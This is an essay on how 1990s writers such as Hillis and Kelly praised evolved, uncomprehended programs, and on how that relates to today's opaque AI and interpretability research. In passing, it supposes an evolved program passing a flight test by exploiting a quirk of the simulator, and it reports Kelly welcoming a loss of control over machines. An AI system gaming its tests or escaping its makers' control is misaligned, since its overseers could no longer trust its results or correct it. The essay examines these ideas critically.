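# 1990s enthusiasm for evolved machines and the later acceptance of AI that no one understands

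## What is being compared, and what does it mean not to understand a machine?

W. Daniel Hillis, who designed supercomputers, described in *Close To The Singularity* (1996) a computer program that he had evolved and could not explain. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, says much the same.

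In the 1990s such programs were mostly laboratory experiments, and a number of popular writers and researchers welcomed them. Today they are ordinary products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, states that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life and that the models' inner workings remain poorly understood. The early enthusiasm may have helped people accept machines that nobody understands, it may only have come first, or both attitudes may have grown out of the same circumstances.

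### Two ways to get a program without writing it

Ordinary software consists of instructions that programmers have chosen. If it misbehaves, someone can usually find the faulty instruction and explain why it is there. In evolutionary computation and neural network training, programmers do not choose the instructions.

Evolutionary computation takes its recipe from biology. In Hillis's version, with a program for putting words in alphabetical order as the goal, it goes like this:

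1. The computer generates a very large number of random sequences of instructions. Hillis speaks of a hundred million.
2. It runs every sequence and scores the result. Nearly all of them fail, but one may happen to put two words in the right order.
3. It keeps the best tenth and deletes the rest (selection).
4. It makes new programs by swapping blocks of instructions between pairs of survivors (recombination).
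5. It alters a few instructions at random (mutation), scores the new generation and goes round again.

Each generation took a few milliseconds on Hillis's machines, so a few hundred thousand generations would take minutes or hours. The computer keeps chance improvements, so they accumulate without anyone needing to know a good way to sort words.

A neural network, by contrast, usually has a fixed layout, and training changes only the numbers in it. The network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives from the previous layer by the strength, or "weight", of the connection, adds up the products and passes a result on. Training begins with weights that do nothing useful. The computer feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and expresses the difference as a single number, the error.

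The next step is gradient descent. Geoffrey Hinton set it out in a survey of learning procedures for such networks in the late 1980s: for every connection, the procedure computes the derivative of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise or fall if that one weight grew a little, and then shifts the weight in the direction that makes the error smaller. In symbols, with *E* for the error and *w* for a weight:

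new *w* = old *w* − step size × ∂*E*/∂*w*

A network with a single connection can show the arithmetic. Suppose it should triple its input, and its weight starts at 1. Given 2, it returns 2 instead of 6, so the squared error is 16. The derivative of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 1.6, to 2.6. The next answer is 5.2, and the squared error drops to 0.64. Another step takes the weight to 2.92, so it is approaching 3 even though no one wrote that number into the program.

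Anyone can see what that one number does, but a large language model has billions of weights, and gradient descent adjusts them together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers run the first stage of training for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, over billions or trillions of examples. During training, the units in the middle layers come to represent features of the data. In a network for images, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to faces, though no programmer specified either feature.

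In both methods, the maker specifies a goal and a procedure, and the procedure finds the solution. As Hillis put it, "I defined what I wanted to accomplish, not how to accomplish it." OpenAI similarly says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

The differences between evolving and training a machine also matter, and they are easy to overlook when both words are used loosely to mean "not designed". Evolution in Hillis's sense tests whole programs and varies them blindly, and most mutations do no good. Gradient descent typically keeps one network and calculates which way to change each weight. It needs an error that changes smoothly as the weights change. Evolution can use any score, which is why it works on lists of instructions. The two methods can also be combined. In 2025 the technology company Cognizant announced a book on neuroevolution, the use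 of evolutionary methods on whole populations of neural networks.

Today's large models are trained mainly by gradient descent, a method researchers had before most of the popular writing on evolved machines appeared. Hinton's survey already describes several gradient-descent procedures as recent discoveries. Anyone who claims that the 1990s enthusiasm shaped present-day AI therefore has to show that it passed on an attitude rather than the central technique.

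### What opacity is

A system is opaque when its makers can see every part and every number in it but cannot say how it produces its results. OpenAI's engineers, for example, can print out any weight in their models but cannot explain what the weights do together.

Researchers at OpenAI found such an account in work published in November 2025. They trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each unit had only a few dozen connections. They then looked for the parts responsible for one simple task in Python, a programming language: ending a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They found a small group of connections, a "circuit", that registers which mark came first, locates it and copies it to the end. The circuit still did the task after they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted those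 few connections. This work meets a demanding but fair standard of understanding, which is to name the parts, say what each contributes, and show that the task needs these parts and no others.

Interpretability research, which tries to find out how a trained model produces its results, has a long way to go. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the technical paper on the same experiments, says of neural networks in general that "we still understand very little about how they work". It also reports that it was difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Still, the quotation-mark circuit suggests that opacity is a matter of degree and may shrink with effort.

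People also call systems opaque for other reasons. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three cases, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) lists as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. In intentional concealment, a company keeps back something it knows about its system. The developers of the most advanced models often do this, partly to protect trade secrets, and publication would fix it. Technical illiteracy means that a person cannot read code, and training or expert help would reduce it. Cognitive mismatch would remain even if everything were published and the reader knew how to code. The mathematics adjusts an enormous number of quantities at once, and the outcome need not fall into steps and concepts of the size that people reason with. This is the only case in which the makers themselves do not understand the system, and the only one that fits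 the definition of opacity above.

Burrell distinguished these forms of opacity because they call for different remedies. Scholars of AI policy still build on her distinction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds three forms that concern the oversight of AI, including one that arises when a company regulates itself.

Some cases don't fit neatly into the list. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes experts who could follow any given connection in a model but can't understand the whole because there are too many connections. These experts aren't illiterate, and no one is hiding anything from them. The paper also argues that trained systems are opaque "in principle", because a trained system has set part of its own program and no person need know which elements came from human choices and which from the data.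 "In principle" seems too strong, because the argument shows that nobody had to know this but leaves open whether somebody could find out.

### Emergence and artificial life

Much of the 1990s writing comes from, or reports on, a field called artificial life, and it relies heavily on the word "emergence". Emergence is organised behaviour of a whole system that arises from interactions between its simple parts and is not specified in any of them. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway even though every car in it drives forwards and no driver planned the jam.

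Artificial life is a field that studies lifelike behaviour by building it in software or hardware. Christopher Langton named the field and wrote the introduction to the proceedings of its first workshop, held at Los Alamos in 1987. *A New Definition of Artificial Life* reprints that introduction, in which he calls emergent behaviour the key concept of the field. Such behaviour arises from many local interactions, with no controller in charge of every part. Biologists had traditionally taken organisms apart to see how they work, whereas artificial-life researchers proposed to put lifelike systems together from the bottom up.

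Langton also concluded in *Artificial Life* that, for some machines, the only way to learn how they will behave is to run them. A machine can be unpredictable in this way without being quite opaque, because each step can still be explained. In a cellular automaton, for example, each cell in a grid changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. The person who wrote the rule can explain every change on the grid but may still have to run the automaton to find out what pattern appears. With a trained network, the reverse is often true. Its developers may have a fair idea of what it will answer to a routine question but no idea how it gets there.

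The vocabulary of emergence is still used in present-day AI, as in OpenAI's sentence about behaviours that "emerge". This is weak evidence of descent, because the word is ordinary English and writers on AI also use it for something Langton did not have in mind: abilities that appear unexpectedly as models improve.

### Four claims that people make about opacity

A writer who reports that no one understands a machine may also make other claims about it, which need separate names. *Fact* is the claim that no one understands the machine. *Permission* is the claim that people may use it anyway. *Precept* is the claim that people should not try to understand it, or should not rely on understanding to design it. *Praise* is the claim that the machine is better because no one understands or controls it.

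An imaginary bakery owner has inherited a spreadsheet that forecasts how many loaves to bake. Her late uncle built it over twenty years by adjusting the formulas until the forecasts came right. Anyone can read all four thousand cells, but nobody can say why the spreadsheet works, and the whole family agrees on that fact. The owner grants permission to use it anyway, because it has rarely been far out. Her accountant refuses permission because he won't order flour based on forecasts he can't check. The owner also pays a student to work out what the formulas do, so she rejects the precept. Her baker accepts the precept and wants the cells left alone, because every past attempt to tidy them made the forecasts worse, but he doesn't admire the muddle. Her brother praises the spreadsheet precisely because nobody's theories about bread ever got into it.

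Each step needs its own argument. The four don't form a strict order, since the brother could admire the spreadsheet and also help the student study it. A person can also accept one half of the precept without the other, refusing to design from theory but still being keen to study the result afterwards.

OpenAI's position in 2025 shows why the labels are useful. The company asserts the fact, and by selling its models it grants permission. But it calls understanding them essential and pays researchers to work on it, which rejects at least the first half of the precept. If a writer of the 1990s asserted the fact and went on to praise, the two would agree on much less than their similar wording suggests.

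### Three explanations of the resemblance

The preparation claim is that the 1990s enthusiasm helped cause the later acceptance of opaque AI. Support for this claim would be stronger if the researchers who made opaque models normal named the earlier books as a reason they were comfortable with such models, or if a distinctive argument could be traced from those books into the researchers' papers.

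The more modest anticipation claim is that the writers of the 1990s foresaw the later attitude, or merely held a similar one, but did not help produce it. Evidence for it would be a group of machine-learning researchers who came to accept opaque models for reasons internal to their work, such as the models making fewer mistakes, and who show no sign of having read the earlier writers.

Defenders of a common-cause explanation look for circumstances that produced both attitudes, such as cheap computing and the failures of hand-designed AI. They would hope to find the same attitude arising independently in groups that had little contact but shared the same experiences. Langton at least hints at the failures of hand-designed AI when he complains that AI researchers had committed themselves to step-by-step programming, a method with no demonstrable relation to the way nature produces intelligence.

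The last two explanations overlap, because the 1990s writers may have had no influence of their own even if the two attitudes share a common cause. But a common cause would also explain why the attitudes are alike. More than one explanation can be partly true. For example, a book may draw a few students into a field whose habits have other origins.

The main texts, by date, are these:

- 1988: Hillis's essay *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior*, in the journal *Daedalus*.
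- 1989: the proceedings of the Los Alamos workshop, with Langton's introduction.
- 1994: *Out of Control*, a popular book on machines and economies that behave like living systems, by Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of the magazine *Wired*.
- 1996: Hillis's *Close To The Singularity*.
- 2001: *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, in which the statistician Leo Breiman defends models that predict well and resist interpretation.
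- 2008: *The End of Theory*, an essay in *Wired* by its editor-in-chief, Chris Anderson, on very large collections of data as a substitute for scientific models.
- 2019: *The Bitter Lesson*, by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who argues that general methods which use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge.
- 2025: Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* and the sparse-circuit work from OpenAI.
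- 2026: the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

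## What did writers of the 1990s praise in machines that no one designed?

Hillis and Kelly praised evolved machines because the machines could adapt to conditions that no engineer had foreseen and do jobs too complicated for engineers to plan. Hillis treated the loss of understanding as an acceptable tradeoff. Kelly mostly did too, but he also wrote about the loss of control as if it were a benefit in itself.

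Kelly stated the hope most plainly in *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of his book *Out of Control*. He wrote that many technicians thought evolution could create both artificial life and artificial intelligence: "We can grow rather than make them." In the opening chapter, *The Made and the Born*, he counts cows and carrots as human inventions, "grown rather than manufactured", because breeders have altered them so much.

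Both men relied on an experiment that Hillis ran on the Connection Machine, a computer he had designed in which 65,536 simple processors worked at once.

### Hillis's sorting experiment

The task was to find a short sorting network, which is a list of comparisons, the same for every input, that puts any set of numbers in order. The numbers travel along parallel lines. At each step, a "comparator" joins two lines, compares the numbers on them and swaps them if the larger comes first.

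Five comparators are enough for four numbers. Starting from 4, 2, 3, 1, they work like this:

| Lines compared | Numbers on lines 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

It's easy to say why this works. The first two comparators put the smaller number of each pair on lines 1 and 3. Comparing those two lines finds the smallest number, comparing lines 2 and 4 finds the largest, and the last comparator puts the two middle numbers in order.

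The problem is much harder with sixteen numbers. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) recounts how experts kept underestimating how far the number of comparators could be reduced. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a method that needed 65 and conjectured that nobody could do better. Two years later Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, reduced the number to 63. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

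Hillis bred a population of 65,536 candidate networks, each with between 60 and 120 comparators. The computer scored every candidate by the share of test inputs it sorted correctly, so a nearly correct network received partial credit. It kept the better half, mated the survivors with near neighbours on a grid, and altered about one site in a thousand at random. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparators, as many as the best design known in 1962.

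Hillis saw two reasons why it got no further. The population had settled on a reasonable solution and couldn't improve without first getting worse. The tests had also become too easy. For example, the small network above still sorts twelve of the sixteen possible strings of four zeros and ones without its last comparator, so most random tests would miss the fault. The string 0, 1, 0, 1 would expose it.

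To fix this, he evolved the tests as well. He added a second population of "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 test cases. A parasite scored a point for every case that the network at its place on the grid failed to sort, while the network gained by sorting them. A parasite that carried 0, 1, 0, 1 would do very well against the shortened network. If many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exploited it multiplied, and the weakness became a disadvantage. The population no longer got stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations, and each network needed only a few tests per generation because the tests that survived were hard ones. The best network now had 61 comparators, one more than Green's.

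Hillis gave evolution a good deal of help. Most of the best known networks begin with the same 32 comparators, so he started every candidate with those and filled in only the rest at random. He also set the minimum length at 60 to match the best human design. But in his popular account, Hillis says programs evolved "from nothing". He may have meant other experiments, since he describes random sequences of instructions there and doesn't mention networks.

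The 1990 paper is also much more restrained. Hillis presents simulated evolution as one search method among several, alongside gradient descent, and admits that nobody had a good understanding of which problems it suited. He prints the 61-comparator network as a diagram and never calls it incomprehensible.

### From sorting to flying

He made the bolder case in *Close To The Singularity*, which first appeared in *The Third Culture*, a collection that John Brockman published in 1995. The argument runs as follows:

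1. Engineers cope with complexity by dividing a machine into parts and agreeing on how the parts connect. The brain doesn't divide so neatly, and engineering a mind box by box would take about three hundred years.
2. Evolution needs no such plan. It has already produced human minds, and computers are now fast enough to imitate it.
3. The resulting program works, although its maker is "unable to tell you how it works".
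4. To find out whether it works, one tests it.
5. This is acceptable even for flying an aeroplane, because people already trust human pilots, whom nobody can explain either.

Hillis thought engineering a mind was possible but hopelessly slow. Yet engineers built his own computer, the Connection Machine, box by box, and he says even its designers didn't really understand how its few hundred billion active parts interacted. If so, engineers can build a useful machine without using evolution and still not fully understand how it works.

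The sorting experiment gives little support to the idea that evolution keeps going where engineering stops, because even with a head start it only came close to a human design from 1969. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* argues against the idea, saying that genetic algorithms are no better than competing methods at deliberate, long-term design because the conditions that make adaptation work so well in nature don't hold in engineering.

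Brains show that evolution can produce minds, but it took an enormously long time. Hillis's answer was to run the generations faster, but his were so short only because alphabetising programs are quick to score. A potential mind would take much longer to score, since it would have to do something intelligent first. Hillis also says that a thinking machine would have to interact with humans and become part of their culture, which would slow the process further because humans can't hold conversations in milliseconds.

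He later became more pessimistic about explanation. In an October 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he recalled that he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but couldn't tell a story about why they sorted numbers. He said that perhaps no such story exists, because people understand things as causes and effects, and some things aren't simple enough for that. His example was a tiny roundworm. Biologists know all of its few hundred nerve cells and how they connect, but still can't explain how the whole works.

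### When testing is enough

For a sorting network, testing really can replace explanation. A network that correctly sorts every string of zeros and ones will correctly sort anything.

If a sorting network fails on any list of numbers, it also fails on at least one string of zeros and ones. Suppose it puts a 9 ahead of a 5, and we then change every number up to 5 in the input to 0 and every larger number to 1. A comparator's result depends only on which number is larger, so the network gives the same output as before with the same replacements made, and a 1 comes out ahead of a 0.

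Sixteen inputs allow 2^16, or 65,536, strings of zeros and ones, whereas sixteen different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders. A computer can test a network on all of these strings almost at once. If the network sorted every string correctly, people could trust it even if no mathematician understood how it worked.

That guarantee depends on the list of comparisons being fixed in advance. A program that chooses its next step based on earlier results could sort every string of zeros and ones and still put a list of names in the wrong order. Hillis calls the program in his popular account "absolutely perfect at alphabetizing". If that program chose its steps this way, no finite set of tests could have shown that it would sort lists of every length correctly.

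Flight software is much harder to test exhaustively. A cockpit with ten instruments, each able to show a hundred different readings, has 100^10, or 10^20, possible combinations at any instant. A computer running a billion tests a second would need more than three thousand years to get through them. Good flying also depends on how the readings change, so the number of cases grows with every second of the flight. Somebody would also have to decide on the right answer in each case, which is harder than checking whether a list is in order, because two good pilots may disagree about whether to go round a storm.

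Hillis told Kelly that he would evolve flight software against parasites that tried to crash the plane, and that he would rather fly with the software that survived than with software he had written himself. This is a good way to find faults because it concentrates the tests where the software is weakest. But the parasites can only find crashes that the simulator can represent, and they may stop finding new ones while some remain. Hillis could check his sorting networks completely, but there is no comparable check for flight software.

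### What the pilot comparison leaves out

Hillis says a human pilot is also a kind of program, produced by "a very similar method", and passengers trust pilots readily. He claims to trust the aeroplane less, because a lot of very smart engineers designed it. He is right that people don't always demand a full explanation before they trust something, since passengers don't ask how the pilot's brain works.

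Passengers have other grounds for confidence in pilots, however, because they know what people are like. Pilots get tired and sometimes panic, but airlines can plan for these weaknesses because humans share them. Human skills also come in predictable combinations, so an examiner who watches a candidate land well in a crosswind doesn't need to check whether the candidate can tell a runway from a river. An evolved program might have passed the same test by exploiting a quirk of the simulator, so the examiner could infer much less from its success.

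Institutions also oversee pilots, who sit exams, fly under supervision, undergo medical checks and can lose their licences. After a near miss, investigators can ask them what they saw and what they meant to do. Pilots are also on board and want to get home, whereas a program has nothing at stake. If a thousand aircraft run the same program, they all have its faults.

An aviation authority could create some of these safeguards for software, such as by demanding long supervised trials and holding the manufacturer liable for crashes. But then the safeguards would justify trusting the software, and it would hardly matter whether evolved programs resemble brains.

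Hillis's own account also gives reason to doubt the phrase "a very similar method". In the same chapter he says that someone who grew up without other humans "isn't a very smart machine at all". Evolution produced the pilot's brain, but instructors taught the pilot to fly and did much of it by explaining things.

### Koza's formulas

Kelly took one of his best examples of evolved programs that are hard to understand from John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *Out of Control*, Kelly says Koza bred mathematical formulas and small programs for tasks such as finding a way through a maze or keeping a broom upright on a moving skateboard. Each formula was a branching structure made from about a dozen basic operations, such as addition and cosine. Koza swapped branches between two formulas that worked fairly well, hoping that a branch would preserve whatever made each parent useful. He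 typically started with 500 to 10,000 random formulas and had a decent one after about 50 generations.

For one problem, Koza used a graph of about 200 points forming two intertwined spirals. He needed a formula that gave the right spiral for each point. He left 10,000 formulas to breed while he was on holiday, and when he came back the machine had produced one that got every point right.

Kelly prints the winning formula in full. It has well over a hundred symbols, mostly nested sines and nested conditions, and he calls it incomprehensible. But he also reports that Koza eventually worked out how it worked by tracing its ancestors. Even school algebra would simplify parts of it. In two places the formula divides *y* by itself, which gives 1, and it repeatedly adds the same two constants instead of using their sum.

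Kelly says that almost any high school algebra student could have described the two spirals in one elegant line. Evolution didn't produce that line because nothing in Koza's set-up rewarded short formulas. In other runs, Koza rewarded them from the start and got simple formulas that worked poorly. Trimming a formula that already worked gave better results.

Koza nevertheless thought simplicity overrated, a mere "human esthetic". Kelly supports him with the example of the nerve circuit that makes a crayfish flip backwards to escape. The circuit looks absurdly complicated, but it works. But simplicity is also useful, because someone with the one-line formula knows what it will do between the 200 points and beyond the edge of the graph. To learn the same about Koza's winner, they would have to run more tests or laboriously trace it.

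### Giving up control

Kelly wrote even more warmly about giving up control than about giving up elegance. In the opening chapter of *Out of Control*, he warns that "we lose control" of machines once we put living forces into them. He calls this the dilemma of all gods, who can't remain "completely sovereign over their finest creations". Later, in *God Games*, he welcomes the loss of control. "Absolute control is absolutely boring", he writes, and "letting go is the only way to win".

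Kelly backs the rhetoric with an argument in *Hive Mind*, the book's second chapter. He argues that a clockwork machine can adjust to changes its designer anticipated, but that to adjust to new ones, a system needs many parts that respond to their own surroundings without waiting for orders. He calls this a swarm system, and his examples include bee colonies, economies and networks of brain cells. The last chapter, *The Nine Laws of God*, adds that when everything in a system connects to everything else, problems move too fast and too widely for any central authority to handle, so control has to come "from the bottom up".

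The trade-off is real, but a designer can control a machine either by dictating each response or by setting the goal and the limits and leaving the responses open. Kelly's argument shows only that the designer must stop dictating every response. Hillis didn't choose the comparators that evolution added, but he alone decided what counted as sorted. Kelly is also more moderate in his own summary of *Out of Control*, where he says people should instil guidelines in their machines and relinquish "some of our total control".

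Kelly knew, though, that setting limits is difficult. He describes a lecture where a student asked the biologist Stuart Kauffman how to keep a system from evolving something unwanted. Kauffman replied that you can't. A breeder who rewards what he wants still can't list everything he would need to rule out.

Kelly also overstated the need for evolution in managing complexity. In *Artificial Evolution* he says that programs with tens of millions of lines of code require a complexity "that only evolution can coordinate", but programmers later wrote programs of that size by hand. In one of his nine laws, he describes something like ordinary engineering, which is to begin with a simple system that works and add modules that can operate independently. Hillis doubted that the brain divides neatly enough for engineers to build a mind that way in a reasonable time.

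### The costs that Kelly conceded

*Hive Mind* follows its list of benefits with a list of five "apparent disadvantages". Swarm systems are:

- *Nonoptimal*: they duplicate effort and waste resources, like a frog that lays thousands of eggs to produce a few young.
- *Noncontrollable*: people can only steer them as a shepherd steers a flock, by working with tendencies that are already there.
- *Nonpredictable*: they produce surprises, which are fun in a video game but would be a national emergency in air traffic control.
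- *Nonunderstandable*: causes spread sideways through the system until nobody can tell what triggered an event.
- *Nonimmediate*: complex ones need time to settle down before they are useful.

Kelly argues that people can use and improve a huge collective of computers without knowing exactly how it works, just as they grow, eat and improve tomatoes without knowing exactly how a tomato cell works. But he adds that we are responsible for a system whether we understand it or not, "so understanding would sure help", and he hopes that researchers will discover the mathematics of swarms. His rule of thumb is to use "clockware" for jobs that demand supreme control and "swarmware" for those that require supreme adaptability. He expects most machines to be a mixture, and he bets that the builders of autonomous robots will sacrifice some adaptability to keep them under control.

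He didn't always follow his own rule, which would make flying an aeroplane entirely or mostly a job for clockware. Elsewhere in the book, he predicts that nobody will understand the evolved software that flies Hillis's plane and that it will work flawlessly. Yet in *Hive Mind* he had accepted "weird glitches" as part of the trade-off.

Enthusiastic readers could easily pass over the cautious half of the book. In his review of *Out of Control*, Howard Rheingold mentioned none of the five disadvantages. He recommended the book as "a conceptual toolkit for creating creation" and wrote that it had changed everything he thought he knew about the meaning of evolution and life.

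### Who made which claim

Sorted by the four claims about opacity, the writers come out like this:

| | Fact | Permission | Precept | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis, 1990 paper | Not claimed | Not discussed | No; he built on human designs | Only for finding short networks |
| Hillis, *Close To The Singularity* | Yes | Yes, even for aircraft | Evolve minds instead of designing them, but look for general principles | Evolved programs are more efficient, but not because they are obscure |
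| Kelly | Yes, for large swarm systems | Yes, except where control matters most | Don't design from the top down, but do study the result | Yes, for the lack of control |
| Koza, as Kelly reports him | Only until he traced the formula | Yes | Don't insist on simplicity | No |

Kelly's place in the last column depends on the distinction between controlling a machine and understanding it. When he says that letting go is the only way to win, he means that a creator who dictates everything will never be surprised, so he is praising a machine that nobody fully controls. He comes closest to praising a machine for being hard to understand in *The Nine Laws of God*, where he advises creators to "forget elegance; if it works, it's beautiful". Even there he admires the machine because it works, and a machine that people understood could work too.

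## Did the researchers who evolved programs give up on understanding them?

Most did not give up. Researchers often admitted they couldn't explain what they had evolved, but they usually treated this as a problem to solve, and in at least one case they worked out most of the explanation. Hillis is harder to classify because he argued both that understanding mattered and that builders could achieve a lot with very little of it.

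### Hillis in 1988

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), Hillis considers the hope that a large enough network of artificial neurons would simply begin to think, much as water molecules form snowflakes. He calls the idea "seductive" because it would allow "constructing intelligence without first understanding it". But he objects that emergence gives a builder no guidance on how to make such a network and no insight into why it would work. He also suspects that people like the idea partly because its obscurity offers anyone who fears a mechanical explanation of the mind "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul".

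He then asks what a builder would need to know, and part of the answer is how much information the machine must hold. He estimates that people commit fewer than 100 bits a second to long-term memory, so a twenty-year-old who never forgot anything would know less than 50 billion bits. He thinks an intelligent machine would need about a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. But he writes that "the key question is one of understanding", and he names experiments on artificial systems, the study of brains and evolution, and mathematical theory as ways to get it.

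Hillis didn't think this understanding had to be complete. Physicists could reproduce whirlpools on a computer with identical particles that moved at a single speed on a hexagonal grid and collided like billiard balls. They didn't need to solve the equations of fluid flow or model the forces between real molecules. But Hillis added that these physicists knew a lot about fluids, which helped them decide which features to keep in the model.

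His other example is his own evolved sorting programs. He says he doesn't understand in detail how they arose or how they work, and that if the simulation had failed he "would have had very little idea about how to fix it". He concludes that a small amount of understanding can be very useful, and that the makers of an emergent intelligence might be just as unable to explain it. Even if they succeeded, he expects the result to be only a substrate for thought, which people would have to fill with human knowledge, much as they teach a child. He admits that all this is "just a dream".

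So Hillis had already pointed out this opacity years before *Close To The Singularity*. By the mid-1990s, he had changed his opinion of the alternative. In 1988 he wrote that symbolic AI, which represents thought as explicit symbols and rules, had produced the most progress. By 1995 he said he had been naive, at least in practical terms, to believe that engineers could build each piece of intelligence.

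The later essay also omits the remark about repairs. It relies on testing, but a test that exposes a fault doesn't reveal its cause, which is the difficulty he described in 1988. He still doesn't treat ignorance as a merit. He says that "we don't quite understand the possibilities" of evolving programs, and finds the prospect of incomprehensible change both frightening and exciting.

Other researchers wanted general principles too. Larry Yaeger, who worked on simulated ecologies at Apple, attended a conference on "emergent computation" at Los Alamos in May 1989, where Hillis presented his sorting experiment. Yaeger's *Notes from the Emergent Computation '89 conference* (1996) calls the almost complete unpredictability of such systems one of their "more annoying aspects". He writes that one hope of the meeting was to work out how the complex behaviour of a whole relates to its simple parts.

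As a partial answer, Langton proposed that a single number, roughly the share of entries in a cellular automaton's rule table that switch a cell on, could indicate how well the automaton computes. The physicist Norman Packard tested the idea by evolving automata for a computing task and found that they clustered near the values Langton considered critical. A group at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, repeated the work and got a different result. They traced Packard's finding to a quirk in his evolutionary program, then set out to explain how their own evolved automata worked.

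### How an evolved automaton takes a majority vote

*The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, 1998) describes a ring of 149 cells, each black (1) or white (0). Within 298 steps, the whole ring should turn black if more than half the cells start black, and white if fewer than half do.

An ordinary program would just count the black cells. In the automaton, a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its three nearest neighbours on each side, so the total isn't available to any cell. The obvious rule, which gives each cell the majority colour among those seven, never succeeded in the group's tests. It produces adjacent blocks of black and white that never change. Mathematicians have proved that no single two-colour rule of this kind can do the task perfectly on rings of every size.

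Seven black or white cells can form 2^7, or 128, patterns. A rule lists an output colour for each pattern, so there are 2^128 possible rules. The group began with 100 random rules, scored each on 100 starting patterns, kept the best 20 and bred the rest of the next generation from them. They stopped after 100 generations and repeated the whole procedure 300 times.

In 11 runs the best rules almost always gave the same answer, so they were right about half the time. In 280 runs the rules gave one answer by default and switched to the other if there was a long enough block of the opposite colour. Long white blocks are more common when white is in the majority, so two typical such rules scored about 65% on 149 cells. On 999 cells, long blocks of both colours appear by chance almost every time, and the scores fell to about 50%.

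The other nine runs produced better rules, the best of which correctly classified 77.5% of random starting patterns on 149 cells and 72.8% on 999. These tests were hard because random patterns usually contain nearly equal numbers of black and white cells.

Under this rule, the ring soon settles into black regions, white regions and checkerboards of alternating black and white. The boundaries between regions keep their form, travel at fixed speeds and produce predictable results when they collide, so the researchers call them "particles".

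| Region on the left | Region on the right | What the boundary does |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | Stays still |
| White | Black | Splits at once into the next two, with a checkerboard between them |
| White | Checkerboard | Moves left, 1 cell per step |
| Checkerboard | Black | Moves right, 1 cell per step |
| Checkerboard | White | Moves left, 3 cells per step |
| Black | Checkerboard | Moves right, 3 cells per step |

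Suppose the ring has settled into one white region of 90 cells and one black region of 59. The white-to-black boundary splits, and its two halves move apart at the same speed, one through the white region and the other through the black. The half in the black region reaches the far end first, after 59 steps, because that region is smaller. There it hits the stationary boundary and produces a fast boundary that moves left, turning the checkerboard white. The fast boundary starts 118 cells behind the other half and gains two cells per step, so it catches up after another 59 steps, when the two cancel out and leave the whole ring white.

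The rule therefore compares two widths through a race. With more regions, many races run at once. Races between small neighbouring regions finish first, and the collisions leave a boundary whose position depends on the difference between the regions' widths. Later races between larger regions start from that boundary.

### How the researchers checked the explanation

To test their explanation based on moving boundaries, the group worked with Wim Hordijk on simplified models that contained no cells, only the types of particle, their speeds, the results of their collisions and how often each type appeared once the ring had settled. If the automaton's accuracy depended on something else, the models should have predicted that accuracy badly.

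The model predicted a score of 77.5% for the best rule, exactly matching the measured score. Its predictions for five of that rule's ancestors were less consistently accurate. The worst was 74.7% for a rule that scored 69.1%, and the researchers traced that error to a slow-fading pattern they had left out of the model.

They also edited the rules, changing two of the 128 entries to stop the checkerboard from spreading. In an ancestor from generation 8 this made no difference, so the checkerboard was doing nothing useful there. In a descendant from generation 17, the same change cut accuracy from 59.5% to 54%. The checkerboard had started as a by-product and later become useful, as sometimes happens with traits in biological evolution.

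The account also explains failures. In one run, a ring that began with 48% black cells settled into 65 black and 44 white cells, with the rest in other patterns. The race then gave black as the answer, which was correct for the settled regions but wrong for the original ring, where most cells were white. Another evolved rule did worse on large rings because its boundaries approached each other at unequal speeds, so a black region of 85 cells could lose to a white one of 64.

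This explanation is strong, but weaker for the first few steps, before the regions form. For their models, the researchers measured the particle frequencies at the end of that phase instead of deriving them from the rule. Still, they could say what most of the process did and predict how well it would work, so they knew far more than that the rule passed its tests.

Crutchfield and colleagues also explain why knowing every detail of the rule was not enough to understand it. The 128 entries describe the rule completely, but they compare reading them to studying the electrons in a pocket calculator to find out how it takes a square root. They had to find larger units, the regions and particles, before they could explain the rule. This bears on Hillis's later suggestion, in the interview with Web of Stories, that his sorting programs, like neural networks, may have no understandable story. He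 had looked at lines of code, which may have been the wrong units for finding one.

It doesn't follow that such units always exist. The automaton was tiny, and most of its patterns were visible to the eye. Its strategy was also less strange than one might expect from blind variation, because it closely resembled a rule that the researchers Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had designed by hand for another purpose.

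Researchers still work on the general problem. *How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata* (2026), for example, cites the earlier work on particles. Interpretability researchers now have a similar aim for neural networks, which are far larger.

### Thompson's circuit

Adrian Thompson evolved a physical circuit, which was harder to explain. He used a chip whose connections can be set by a string of bits and selected for configurations that could tell two tones apart. After several thousand generations he had one that worked.

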